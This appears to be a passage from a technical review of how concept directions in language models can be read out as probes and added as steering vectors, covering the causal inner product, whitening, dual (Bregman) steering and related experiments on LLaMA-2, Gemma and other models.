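Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tested whether the eigenvectors of Cov(γ) matter. These are the axes of the cloud of token vectors, and each has an eigenvalue, the variance along that axis. They transferred concept directions from one language to another in 17 models and four language pairs. Whitening with the real covariance beat a method without whitening in 50.3% of cases, and whitening with random eigenvectors and the same eigenvalues did so in 51.0%. This counts against the causal inner product for that task. But whitening gave almost no benefit either way, and the experiment didn't test whether Cov(γ)⁻¹ produces cleaner steering vectors.

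Another of their results fits the duality better. Differences between the unembedding vectors of word pairs lie mostly along high-variance axes of Cov(γ), while differences between hidden states for the same concepts lean towards low-variance axes. Multiplying by Cov(γ)⁻¹ divides a vector's component along each axis by the variance along that axis, so λ̄ should lean further towards low-variance axes than γ̄ does. The agreement is only rough, since in 4 of the 17 models the hidden-state differences leaned no further towards low-variance axes than random directions did.

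### One vector for both jobs

An inner product can also be used to change coordinates so that the reading and writing directions coincide. A positive-definite matrix M has a square root M^(1/2), the positive-definite matrix whose product with itself is M. Replace each unembedding vector γ with M^(1/2)γ and each context embedding λ with M^(−1/2)λ. This is the earlier change of coordinates with A = M^(1/2), so every probability stays the same. The writing direction becomes

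M^(−1/2)λ̄_W = M^(−1/2)Mγ̄_W = M^(1/2)γ̄_W,

which is also what the reading direction becomes. In the example, M^(1/2) is approximately [[0.949, −0.316], [−0.316, 1.423]]. Both (1, 0) and (1, −0.75) turn into (0.949, −0.316), while the two directions for language turn into (0.316, 0.949). The gender and language vectors now have a dot product of zero.

With M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, this change of coordinates is whitening. In whitened coordinates the dot product is the causal inner product, so you can add a probe's weights directly as a steering vector. Outside steering, *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on unwhitened unembedding vectors found no meaningful features. This supports whitening in practice, though whitening may have helped simply by putting all directions on the same scale.

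### When can you add the probe itself?

Adding γ̄_W unchanged is correct when λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W is a positive multiple of γ̄_W, which happens exactly when γ̄_W is an eigenvector of Cov(γ). In the four-word vocabulary, Cov(γ) maps the gender probe (1, 0) to (0.34, 0.12), which points in a different direction, so the probe needs converting.

If γ̄_W is perpendicular to the γ̄ vectors of all separable concepts, as the earlier condition requires, then the formula Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ makes it an eigenvector of Cov(γ). The eigenvector condition is easier to check than the earlier one because it requires only γ̄_W and the unembedding table.

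The condition holds for every concept when Cov(γ) is a multiple of the identity, meaning that the token vectors vary equally in all directions. If they vary almost equally, a probe needs only a small correction. When the largest variance is κ times the smallest, the cosine between γ̄_W and Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W is at least 2√κ/(1 + κ), by the Kantorovich inequality. This bound is 0.8 for κ = 4 and about 0.2 for κ = 100. The four-word vocabulary has variances of 0.4 and 0.1 along its axes, and the cosine between its gender probe and steering vector is exactly 0.8, the minimum for κ = 4.

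Some real models may be close to this ideal. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) subtracted the average token vector from the unembedding tables of two LLaMA-2 Chat models and found that the singular values fell in a narrow range. But κ could still be fairly large, because the plot leaves out the top and bottom 1% of singular values, and the variances along the axes are proportional to the squares of the singular values. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that training often aligns γ̄ and λ̄, even though the objective doesn't require it. This varies between models, though, and the dot product works much worse in Gemma-2B than in LLaMA-2.

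### From word pairs to a steering vector

The procedure of Park, Choe and Veitch has six steps:

1. Collect word pairs that differ only in the concept, and keep those in which both words are single tokens. Use many pairs, because any one pair is ambiguous. As Nguyen and Leng point out, "king" and "queen" also differ in their first letter and in their place in a pack of cards.
2. For each pair, subtract γ(Y(0)) from γ(Y(1)). Average the differences to get γ̃_W, a first estimate of the reading direction.
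3. Subtract the average token vector from every row of the unembedding table and compute the covariance matrix Cov(γ), giving every token equal weight. For LLaMA-2 this is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, and the same one serves for all concepts.
4. Solve Cov(γ)v = γ̃_W for v, which gives v = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̃_W. If some variances are close to zero, small errors in γ̃_W can have a huge effect on v. Adding a small multiple of the identity to Cov(γ) prevents this, as Acharya and colleagues do, but makes the result slightly more like the original probe.
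5. Divide both γ̃_W and v by √(γ̃_Wᵀv). The results are γ̄_W, which now has length 1 under the causal inner product, and λ̄_W.
6. Add αλ̄_W to the context embedding and compute the logits as usual. The experiments on LLaMA-2 use values of α up to 0.4.

For any two tokens y and y′, steering changes the log-odds of y′ over y by exactly αλ̄_Wᵀ(γ(y′) − γ(y)), so you can predict the side effects before running the model. This formula holds even if Assumption 3.3 is false.

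Converting a trained probe starts at step 4, with the probe's weights in place of γ̃_W. The probe must be trained on context embeddings, because Cov(γ) describes the space in which the model computes its logits, and a middle layer may use quite different coordinates. Even at the last layer, Cov(γ) weights a token the same whether or not it is a plausible next word, so Park, Nief and colleagues later replaced it with a covariance that depends on the text.

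## Do the paired directions read and steer as predicted at the output layer?

The theory predicts that the reading direction γ̄ should detect its concept in ordinary texts, even though γ̄ comes from word pairs alone. It also predicts that adding the writing direction λ̄ should change the log-odds of its own concept but not those of separable concepts. Park, Choe and Veitch tested both predictions in LLaMA-2 with their 27 concepts.

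Both tests depend on whether the word pairs for a concept agree on a direction. The test with left-out pairs showed that they do for every concept except thing⇒part, which had 13 pairs. That test used the causal inner product and compared the results with those for 100,000 random word pairs. Thing⇒color, with pairs such as "ant" and "black", passed. The thing⇒part pairs may not agree because a part of a thing can be almost anything, whereas colours are a small family of similar words.

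### Reading French and Spanish

The reading test used γ̄ for French⇒Spanish as a probe on 218 French and 214 Spanish passages from Wikipedia. Each passage stopped just before a word from a bilingual dictionary, such as "musique" or "música". The passages were not translations of each other, so they differed in much more than language.

Because γ̄ has no offset, French passages should score below zero and Spanish passages above it, which is a stricter prediction than for a trained probe. The histograms of the scores are consistent with this. The male⇒female direction, used as a probe on the same passages, did not separate them. The paper gives no accuracy or AUROC for these probes and does not compare them with trained ones.

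Language is also an easy case, because a French passage nearly always continues in French. The test therefore can't show whether γ̄ reads the language of the next word, as it should in theory, or the language of the text so far.

### Steering "king" towards "queen"

For the steering test, ChatGPT-4 wrote short texts whose next word should be "king", such as "Arthur was a legendary". Park, Choe and Veitch kept the 15 for which LLaMA-2 gave "king" the highest probability. They added αλ̄ to the context embedding, raising α from 0 to 0.4, and tracked the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and of "King" against "king".

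Adding λ̄ for male⇒female raised the first and left the second almost unchanged. Adding the vector for lower⇒upper raised the second and left the first almost unchanged, and adding the one for French⇒Spanish changed neither much. Theorem 2.5 predicts all three results.

The 15 texts add less evidence than they seem to, because the log-odds of "queen" against "king" change by the same amount in every text. That change equals α times the causal inner product of γ̄ with the step from "king" to "queen", so for a given α it depends only on the unembedding table. The test with left-out pairs measured the same inner product for other words.

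That test is better evidence because its averages leave out the pair being tested, while the steering vectors come from the average of all the pairs. If "king" and "queen" are one of the 11 pairs for male⇒female, some of the steering effect comes from including them in the average. Even if 11 steps of equal length were all orthogonal to one another, adding the λ̄ computed from their average would still shift each pair's log-odds by 1/√11, or about 30%, of the shift for parallel steps.

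The context matters once other words compete with "king" and "queen". The paper lists the five most likely next tokens for three of the texts. These are the top ones:

| Text | α = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long live the | king | Queen | queen | queen | queen |
| The prince matured and eventually became the | king | king | em | queen | queen |
| In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a | king | king | her | woman | woman |

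After "Long live the", "king" drops to fifth place at α = 0.2 and out of the top five at 0.3, where "lady", "woman" and "women" follow the two spellings of "queen". The vector also has a small effect on capitalisation. "Queen" ranks above "queen" at 0 and 0.1 but below it from 0.2 onwards, and this order could not reverse if the vector left capitalisation alone, because the ratio of their probabilities would stay fixed. The effect may be tiny, since the two words could have started with nearly equal probabilities.

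In the text about the monarchy, "queen" never rises above second place, because "woman" stays ahead of it. Park, Choe and Veitch count "her" among the words that reflect the female direction. But "her" was already in fourth place before any steering, and "usually a her" makes little sense unless "her" is the start of "hereditary". Steering probably raised the token because it is also a feminine pronoun, although "hereditary" has nothing to do with gender.

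### Was the conversion necessary?

In these experiments, Park, Choe and Veitch added only λ̄ to the context embeddings, not the unconverted probe γ̄ or a mean difference. Their results therefore show that λ̄ can steer, but not that it steers better than γ̄.

Their angle measurements partly fill this gap. Adding γ̄_W has an average side effect on a concept Z proportional to the dot product of γ̄_W and γ̄_Z, while adding λ̄_W has one proportional to the causal inner product of the same two vectors. Comparing the two inner products therefore compares the average side effects of the two steering vectors.

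An appendix to the paper makes this comparison for all pairs of the 27 concepts. In LLaMA-2, most separable concepts are nearly orthogonal under the dot product too, so adding γ̄ would have left most of the other concepts almost unchanged, much as adding λ̄ did. In Gemma-2B, the dot product does not separate the concepts, while the causal inner product still does. The steering experiments used LLaMA-2, where comparing γ̄ with λ̄ might have shown little difference for most concepts. The same comparison in Gemma-2B should favour λ̄.

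Why the models differ is uncertain. Park, Choe and Veitch suggest that the way LLaMA-2 was initialised or trained may favour token vectors that vary about equally in all directions. Gemma-2B uses the same table for its input and unembedding vectors, which may cause them to be distributed differently.

Even in LLaMA-2, the conversion matters for some concepts. The γ̄ vector for frequent⇒infrequent, with pairs such as "bad" and "terrible", has a large dot product with those of many separable concepts, so adding it would shift those concepts too, and adding theirs would change how common the predicted words are. The causal inner products between the same vectors are much smaller.

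English⇒French shows a different problem. Its dot product with French⇒German is low, so adding its γ̄ would hardly change the odds between French and German words, and would raise German words against English ones almost as much as French words. Its causal inner product with French⇒German is high, so adding its λ̄ does change the odds between French and German words, as steering toward French should.

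### Orthogonality where there should be none

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* attributes the near-orthogonality to whitening and high dimension. It gives the extreme case of a model with no more tokens than dimensions, where whitening could make all the token vectors orthogonal, whatever the angles between them were before. One could then sort the letters a to f into invented categories and still find the predicted right angles between them. Real vocabularies are larger, so the right angles are only approximate.

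An earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, lists the words used in its tests. One of the nonsense categories that came out nearly orthogonal contains "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine".

This objection makes it less impressive that λ̄ doesn't affect other concepts, because most directions in 4,096 dimensions would barely affect a given concept. The evidence that λ̄ moves its own concept still holds, because a left-out step would also be nearly orthogonal to the average of the other steps by chance, and in 26 of the 27 concepts it clearly wasn't.

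A proper test of the other half would need concepts that the unconverted probe disturbs, such as frequent⇒infrequent in LLaMA-2. Gemma-2B should provide many more.

The critique also doesn't show that all the geometry is an artefact. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a hierarchical arrangement of word vectors from how often words appear near one another. In both word2vec vectors and language models, the main axes of variation separate broad categories first and finer ones later. The paper calls this geometry "real and robust", but finds that it need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

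An experiment with 27 concepts in 4,096 dimensions also has too few concepts to show what happens when concepts outnumber dimensions. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. Their three concepts are the signs of the coordinates of a point in three dimensions, and each sign can change independently. If a model represents these concepts in only two dimensions, no causal inner product can make all three orthogonal.

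### Eight languages in three newer models

Marinov and colleagues repeated much of the work in June 2026 with Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They tested 28 contrasts, one for each pairing of eight languages (four Germanic and four Romance), and three other concepts. Left-out word pairs agreed clearly for male⇒female, moderately for most pairs of languages, and more weakly for close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish.

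In their reading test on Qwen3-4B, directions involving French or Spanish separated French passages from Spanish ones, and male⇒female did not, as expected. But Italian⇒Portuguese also separated them to some extent, although neither language appeared in the passages. The LLaMA-2 paper had not emphasised this side effect. It may occur because a Spanish text makes Portuguese words more likely relative to Italian ones than a French text does. A probe for one pair of languages may therefore respond to differences between another pair.

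Capitalisation shows a similar overlap in both studies. In LLaMA-2, lower⇒upper has a noticeable causal inner product with every language-pair direction except French⇒Spanish. Marinov and colleagues found that directions involving German overlap with capitalisation, which fits the German rule of capitalising all nouns. Steering a model towards German should therefore also produce more capital letters, as correct German requires.

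Adding λ̄ at strengths from 0 to 1 generally moved the log-odds in the expected direction, but control over the generated text was limited and depended heavily on the context and on how the tokenizer split words. A shift in the log-odds between two tokens does not guarantee that the model will output either of them, and a single word in the new language may not be enough to change the rest of the sentence.

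### Concepts without word pairs

Single-token word pairs can't define truthfulness. "The earth is flat" is false, but no one word in it is the untruthful one. Nguyen and Leng (2025) start from pairs of prompts instead, one with the concept and one without it. If dᵢ is the difference between the hidden states of the i-th pair, their estimate of the steering direction is

λ̄ ∝ Σ dᵢ / ‖Ψdᵢ‖.

The matrix Ψ is either the identity or Cov(γ)^(1/2), which measures lengths in the whitened coordinates. The formula is the maximum-likelihood estimate if the rescaled differences Ψdᵢ/‖Ψdᵢ‖ scatter symmetrically around one direction. Ψ affects only how much each pair counts. Differences between hidden states are already displacements, so Ψ doesn't need to convert a reading direction into a writing one.

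Nguyen and Leng derived a truthfulness direction from six questions with true and false answers. They tested how well it reads truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with tempting false answers. Picking the answer with the best truthfulness score gave 59.7% accuracy in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 Chat, compared with 31.0% when the model answered in the standard way. A direction from principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which the data vary most, reached 58.2%. So most of the gain came from reading the hidden states with either direction, and the new formula added only 1.5 percentage points.

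They tested steering only on concepts that have word pairs, at the last layer of LLaMA-2 and with the same 15 texts about kings. Their vectors for male⇒female and lower⇒upper moved the log-odds in the right direction, while those from principal component analysis moved them in the wrong direction. Some of that failure may be trivial, since the sign of a principal axis is arbitrary. They did not compare their vectors with γ̄ or with the λ̄ of Park, Choe and Veitch.

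Other work relaxes different restrictions. Park, Choe and colleagues study noun categories, which need no natural opposite, and cover more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", and looks for their categories in the middle layers.

### Has anyone compared the two vectors directly?

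No published experiment seems to have added γ̄ and λ̄ to the same context embeddings and compared the results, but two studies from 2026 come close.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) steers a model from one tool to another with the mean difference between hidden states. The cosine between this vector and the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two tools' first tokens averages about 0.19 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.24 in Qwen 3 4B, compared with about 0.013 for random directions. The vectors that steer and the vectors that read the output are therefore related but far from parallel. The duality allows this, since Lemma 2.4 requires only a positive dot product between λ̄ and γ̄. However, the comparison doesn't test whether Cov(γ)⁻¹ converts one into the other.

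Park, Nief and colleagues added two kinds of vector at the output layer of Gemma-3-4B. The first is the mean difference between context embeddings, which is a displacement like λ̄. The second is the mean difference between expected unembedding vectors, which is in the same space as γ̄. A text's expected unembedding vector is the average of all γ(y), weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. Both kinds of vector work as probes, and adding either raises the probability of the target concept.

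Their side effects differ as the duality suggests. Adding the difference between expected unembedding vectors often moved probability to unrelated words. Adding the difference between context embeddings usually moved little probability to them, although it could still change how the other words ranked. Neither vector comes from word pairs or uses the causal inner product, and the two groups of texts differed in more than the target concept. Park, Nief and colleagues judged the results by probabilities instead of log-odds, because log-odds within chosen word pairs can stay fixed while probability moves to other words.

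## What changes when steering is judged by probabilities instead of logits?

Park, Choe and Veitch judged steering by the log-odds within chosen pairs of words. Park, Nief and colleagues object that a word's probability also depends on the logits of all the other tokens.

Suppose a model gives "king" a probability of 0.5, "queen" 0.1 and "friend" 0.4, and we want to raise the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 2. Raising the logit of "queen" by 2 lowers the probability of "friend" to 0.24. Raising the logit of "queen" by 1 and lowering that of "king" by 1 increases the probability of "friend" to 0.47. Both changes have the same effect on the log-odds of "queen" against "king", so measuring only those log-odds would not reveal the different effects on "friend".

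Ideally "friend" would stay at 0.4, since it has nothing to do with gender. Raising the logit of "queen" by 1.27 and lowering that of "king" by 0.73 keeps it there, with "king" at 0.24 and "queen" at 0.36. But the right split between raising and lowering depends on the two words' starting probabilities, so no single steering vector can keep "friend" fixed in every context.

### Adding the probe to the average predicted word

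Park, Nief and colleagues describe a prediction by its expected unembedding vector, which they call the dual coordinate:

φ(λ) = E[γ | λ] = Σ P(y | λ) γ(y).

If "king" is at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0) and "friend" at (0, 1), then the dual coordinate φ of the starting prediction is (0.1, 0.4), and the gender probe is β = γ(queen) − γ(king) = (1, 0). Adding 0.26β to φ gives (0.36, 0.4). The only probabilities over these three words that give this average are 0.24 for "king", 0.36 for "queen" and 0.4 for "friend". The addition has therefore moved 0.26 of the probability from "king" to "queen" and left the probability of "friend" unchanged.

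Dual steering looks for a context embedding λₜ with φ(λₜ) = φ(λ₀) + tβ, whereas the usual method, which Park, Nief and colleagues call Euclidean steering, sets λₜ = λ₀ + tβ.

A probe β can be added to φ because both transform like unembedding vectors when the coordinates change. φ is an average of unembedding vectors, and a probe made from word pairs is a difference between them. A trained probe transforms the same way. A change of coordinates that turns each unembedding vector γ into Aγ also turns φ into Aφ and β into Aβ, but it turns λ into (A⁻¹)ᵀλ. Adding tβ to φ therefore describes the same change in any coordinates, unlike adding it to λ.

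The two coordinates are linked by the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, F(λ) = log Σ exp(λᵀγ(y)). Its gradient is φ(λ). Its matrix of second derivatives is Cov[γ | λ], the covariance of the unembedding vectors when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability. The KL divergence from the original prediction to the steered one is

KL(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ) = F(λ) − F(λ₀) − φ(λ₀)ᵀ(λ − λ₀).

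This quantity, the height of F above its tangent plane at λ₀, is a Bregman divergence. When F is strictly convex, λ and φ determine each other, and this pairing is called Bregman duality.

A straight line in one coordinate is usually a curve in the other, so straight lines drawn between the same endpoints in each coordinate pass through different predictions. Park, Nief and colleagues show this with the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog" in a model that matches captions to images. Halfway between the captions' λ values, the model strongly favours a picture of a black-and-white dog, which fits both captions, whereas halfway between their φ values, it spreads its probability over the pictures that fit either one. Averaging λ averages the logits, which multiplies probabilities together and so favours outputs that are likely at both endpoints. Averaging φ is closer to averaging the probabilities.

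In a real model such as Gemma-3-4B, dual steering can't move probability from "king" to "queen" while keeping every other token's probability fixed. The model has about 262,000 tokens but only a few thousand dimensions, so many sets of probabilities share the same φ, and the softmax can produce only one of them.

### What Theorem 3.1 guarantees

The theorem has two parts. Fix a probe β and a target score c, and consider all context embeddings with βᵀλ = c. If one of them, λ̂, has the smallest KL(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ), then

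φ(λ̂) = φ(λ₀) + tβ for some number t.

So dual steering reaches a given probe score with the least total change in the prediction. The proof takes the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to λ, which is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At the minimum, this gradient can have no component along any direction that keeps the score at c, because moving along it would lower the divergence further. The gradient must therefore be a multiple of β.

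The second part is about unintended changes and needs two assumptions. First, the probe is perfect, meaning that P(W = 1 | λ) = σ(βᵀλ + b) for every λ. Second, the prediction is concept-factorizable at λ₀ and at every λ with the target score. Park, Nief and colleagues define this by treating each counterfactual pair as a single item, so "father" and "mother" become "parent", while a neutral word such as "friend" is its own item. A prediction is concept-factorizable if the model could have produced it by first drawing an item from a distribution P^Z and then, if the item is a pair, choosing the male or female word with the same probabilities P^W for every pair.

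Under this assumption the total divergence splits in two:

KL(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ) = m₀ KL(P^W_λ₀ ‖ P^W_λ) + KL(P^Z_λ₀ ‖ P^Z_λ),

where m₀ is the probability that the original prediction gives to all the pairs together. The first term is the intended change, and a perfect probe makes it the same for every λ with score c. Whatever minimises the total must therefore also minimise the second term, which is the off-target effect.

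These assumptions are demanding. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a prediction is concept-factorizable exactly when all the pairs have the same log-odds. After "He is my", for example, "mother" would have to be as unlikely relative to "father" as "sister" is relative to "brother". Combining this result with the perfect probe gives an even stricter condition, because the step γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) would have to equal β in both length and direction for every pair. The definition of the unembedding direction γ̄ allowed the lengths to differ.

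Only the second part depends on this. The first part holds for any vector β, even one that is useless as a probe. Park, Nief and colleagues note that the two steering methods differ whether or not predictions factorize.

### Taking many small steps

Computing λ̂ directly is awkward because not every value of φ corresponds to a prediction. φ is an average of unembedding vectors, so it has to lie inside the region they enclose. In the example, adding 0.6β to φ would require "king" to have a probability of −0.1.

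Park, Nief and colleagues therefore follow the path in small steps. When λ changes by a small Δλ, φ changes by approximately Cov[γ | λ]Δλ, so the step that moves φ along β solves Cov[γ | λ]Δλ = εβ for a small ε. In the example, the covariance at the start is [[0.09, −0.04], [−0.04, 0.24]], and the solution for ε = 1 is (12, 2). Relative to "friend", this direction raises the logit of "queen" five times as fast as it lowers the logit of "king". Because "king" starts with five times the probability of "queen", a small step adds about as much probability to "queen" as it takes from "king".

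The equation often has no solution. If the model gives all its probability to "king" and "friend", the covariance contains only the variation between those two words, and no combination of it points from "king" to "queen". Real predictions are often this concentrated. The fix is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix, and the algorithm becomes:

1. Compute Cov[γ | λ] from the current prediction.
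2. Solve (Cov[γ | λ] + αI)v = β for v.
3. Replace λ with λ + ηv/‖v‖, where η is a small step size.
4. Repeat until the concept is probable enough.

Suppose "king" has probability 0.6, "friend" has 0.4 and "queen" has almost zero. With α = 0.005, the value used in the experiments, v is (200, 0). This raises the logit of "queen" without changing the odds between "king" and "friend". After enough such steps, "queen" has a noticeable probability, the covariance includes gender, and the original equation works again. Park, Nief and colleagues observed this in their models. At first φ did not move closely along β. The alignment improved over the early steps, then declined once the prediction concentrated on the new words.

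The covariance also determines how much a small steering step changes the output probabilities. For a small step Δλ, the KL divergence between the distributions before and after steering is about ½ΔλᵀCov[γ | λ]Δλ. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this quantity as half the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. It is therefore zero for a step that raises every logit equally, and small for a step that changes only the logits of very improbable tokens. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) checked a version of this formula for earlier layers on 11 models. Across 99 measurements, the ratio of actual to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

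Adding the probe β changes the probe's output most per unit of Euclidean length, but adding Cov[γ | λ]⁻¹β changes it most for a given small KL divergence. Wang and colleagues prove that the two directions are equally good only when β is an eigenvector of Cov[γ | λ]. This is the earlier eigenvector condition with the context's covariance in place of the vocabulary's. If the largest variance is κ times the smallest, adding β causes at most (1 + κ)²/(4κ) times as much KL divergence as adding Cov[γ | λ]⁻¹β for the same change in the probe's output. This bound is about 1.6 for κ = 4 and 25.5 for κ = 100.

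### How dual steering relates to the causal inner product

The causal inner product converts a probe into a steering direction using Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse covariance over the whole vocabulary. This conversion is a special case of dual steering. At λ = 0 every logit is zero, so the softmax gives every token the same probability. Cov[γ | λ] then weights all tokens equally and therefore equals Cov(γ). With α = 0, the first step of dual steering from λ = 0 is along Cov(γ)⁻¹β, and for β = γ̄_W this is the embedding direction λ̄_W. This connection between the two methods follows directly from their formulas, but no published source seems to state it.

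The causal inner product therefore treats every context as if the model gave every next word the same probability. This does no harm with the earlier vocabulary of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", where every λ makes the gender and the language of the next word independent, so both methods give the same direction in every context. When the vocabulary also includes "friend", which has no counterpart, the methods give different directions. The table compares three ways to raise the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 2.

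| Method | Logit changes relative to "friend" | king | queen | friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | none | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Add β to λ | queen +2 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Add a multiple of Cov(γ)⁻¹β to λ | queen +1, king −1 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Dual steering | queen +1.27, king −0.73 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The vocabulary covariance splits the change equally between the two words, which would be right if they had started out equally likely. It still does better here than the unconverted probe, but it doesn't always. When the log-odds change by only 0.2, adding β lowers the probability of "friend" to 0.391, while adding the converted vector raises it to 0.415.

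The result of adding β also depends on the unembedding vector of "friend". If that vector were (1, 1), the logit of "friend" would rise as fast as that of "queen", and "friend" would reach a probability of 0.70. The other two methods would give the same probabilities as before. So the conversion by Cov(γ)⁻¹ removes one source of side effects, the overlap between the probe and the vectors of other words, but it can't correct for how probable each word is in the context.

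### Tests in a language model and an image model

Park, Nief and colleagues tested dual steering at the output layer of Gemma-3-4B with concepts such as verb⇒third-person ("maintain" to "maintains"), verb⇒ing, verb⇒past and English⇒French. They collected more than 300 word pairs with Claude's help and took contexts from C4, a large web-text dataset. A context counted as an example of a concept's starting value if its three most likely next tokens were all first words in the pairs and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. Examples of the target value had to meet the same requirement with the second words.

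They also used MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images. The caption's vector serves as λ, the image vectors serve as γ, and the softmax gives each image's probability. Some images were synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, with concepts such as yellow⇒green. Others were photographs from the COCO dataset, with concepts such as dog⇒cat and carrot⇒broccoli. A photo of a dog and a bicycle is paired with one of a cat and a bicycle. A photo of a dog and a cat has both values, so it counts as neutral and steering should not change its probability.

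For each concept, they computed the two mean differences described earlier from the same training contexts. They call the difference between context embeddings, Δμ, primal and the difference between expected unembedding vectors dual. They then steered held-out contexts along each direction in two separate ways, by adding the direction to λ and by dual steering, until the target concept's share of the probability on the pairs reached 0.9999.

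They measured off-target effects in three ways:

- the total probability of all the pairs, which should stay constant
- the KL divergence between the original and the steered P^Z
- changes in the ranking of the items in P^Z, where an item that falls from first to second place adds half its original probability to the score

Dual steering preserved the rest of the prediction better than ordinary addition on all three measures, in both models. Park, Nief and colleagues report that this held for either direction. They plot the results as curves for each concept and give no overall figure for the size of the advantage.

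One of the paper's examples is the text "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Dual steering towards the third person moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Adding the probe to λ instead moved much of the probability to the word "to" partway through. With the caption "a photo of one cat" and the concept cat⇒dog, adding the probe made a photo of a cat and a dog the most likely image partway through.

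Three words are enough to show how steering from one word to another can temporarily make a third more likely. Suppose "king" starts with probability 0.9, "queen" with 0.001 and "friend" with 0.099, and the steering vector raises the logit of "queen" as fast as it lowers the logit of "king", leaving that of "friend" unchanged. When "king" and "queen" become equally likely, "king" has fallen by a factor of 30 relative to "friend", "queen" has risen by the same factor, and "friend" has a probability of 0.62. With further steering, the probability of "friend" falls again. An experiment that measured only the start and the end could miss this rise, but in practice people often steer at moderate strength and stop somewhere in the middle.

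The experiments show that dual steering beats adding an unconverted direction, but they don't show how much of that improvement the simpler conversion by Cov(γ)⁻¹ would have achieved. Dual steering also takes more computation, because it needs a new covariance at every step. Park, Nief and colleagues made this practical by using only the 20,000 most likely tokens and solving the equation approximately.

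### Why adding the mean difference often works anyway

Even without any conversion, adding the primal mean difference often kept the off-target KL divergence low.

To explain this, Park, Nief and colleagues start from a minimisation that ordinary addition does solve. Let δ be a displacement in the space of λ, and use it as a probe on φ, with the score δᵀφ(λ). Among all predictions with a given score, λ₀ + tδ has the smallest KL(P_λ ‖ P_λ₀). Here the steered prediction comes first, whereas Theorem 3.1 puts the original one first. For concept-factorizable predictions this divergence splits into

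m KL(P^W_λ ‖ P^W_λ₀) + KL(P^Z_λ ‖ P^Z_λ₀),

where m is the total probability of the pairs after steering. In Theorem 3.1 the corresponding weight, m₀, came from the original prediction and was fixed. Now the divergence can shrink if m does, so the minimum tends to take probability away from the pairs and give it to unrelated words.

If m stays about constant during steering, this incentive disappears. The first term is then fixed for a given P^W, and adding δ minimizes the off-target divergence. Steering can leave m about constant when the original prediction gives nearly all its probability to words in the pairs and δ raises the logits of those words more than the logits of neutral ones. Park, Nief and colleagues found that the primal mean difference often kept m nearly constant.

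A likely reason is the choice of contexts. Adding all of Δμ to the average context embedding of the starting group gives exactly the average of the target group. In both groups, the verb pairs account for at least 0.7 of the probability in every context, so adding Δμ moves from one region where these verbs dominate to another. The dual mean difference has no such property when added to λ. The result may therefore not hold in contexts where the concept's words have only a small share of the probability.

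The comparison also depends on the measure. Dual steering still changed the ranking of the other items less than adding the primal mean difference did. If the most likely token is always chosen, the ranking may matter more than the divergence.

### When the probe is wrong

Dual steering follows the probe it is given, including any errors from the training data, which it cannot detect. For example, with the vocabulary "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", consider the contaminated probe γ̄_W + 0.5γ̄_Z, whose French term γ̄_Z comes from a mistake in the training data. Adding this probe to φ moves 0.05 of the probability from English to French for every 0.10 that it moves from male to female.

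Park, Nief and colleagues found that their own probes violated the theorem's assumption. At the same probe score, states reached by dual steering usually gave the target concept a lower probability than real contexts did. This may be because dual steering minimises the total change needed to reach a given score, and changing the concept counts towards that total. If some states have a high score without much of the concept, reaching them takes less change, so dual steering will tend to produce them. Steering further can make up for the shortfall, but it causes a larger change elsewhere.

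The guarantee also covers only one prediction at a time. In generated text, a changed word alters the context for every later word. Entesari and colleagues, who search for steering vectors that raise a reward while keeping ½ΔλᵀCov[γ | λ]Δλ low, prove that for small vectors and a fixed sequence length, this change in context hardly affects the gradient of the total KL divergence over the sequence. Their result does not cover large vectors.

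All of this applies to the output layer, where few people steer. Wang and colleagues extend the cost to earlier layers, and *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers* (Kerce, 2026) found that the covariance becomes nearly degenerate in those layers of standard transformers. Even at the output layer, Park, Nief and colleagues tested dual steering only with mean differences, although their theorem assumes the kind of probe that logistic regression produces.

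## How is the mean difference related to a trained probe?

The conversions so far start from the unembedding table, but trained probes and mean differences come from the hidden states of labelled texts, often at a middle layer where the theorems about λ̄ don't apply. A covariance matrix also relates these two vectors, but it is the covariance of the hidden states rather than of the unembedding vectors.

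### The probe that separates two classes best

A probe with weights w gives the two classes average scores that differ by wᵀΔμ. Within each class the scores have variance wᵀΣ_Ww, where Σ_W is the covariance of the hidden states within a class, averaged over both classes in proportion to their size. Linear discriminant analysis looks for the w that makes the gap as large as possible compared with the spread:

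J(w) = (wᵀΔμ)² / (wᵀΣ_Ww).

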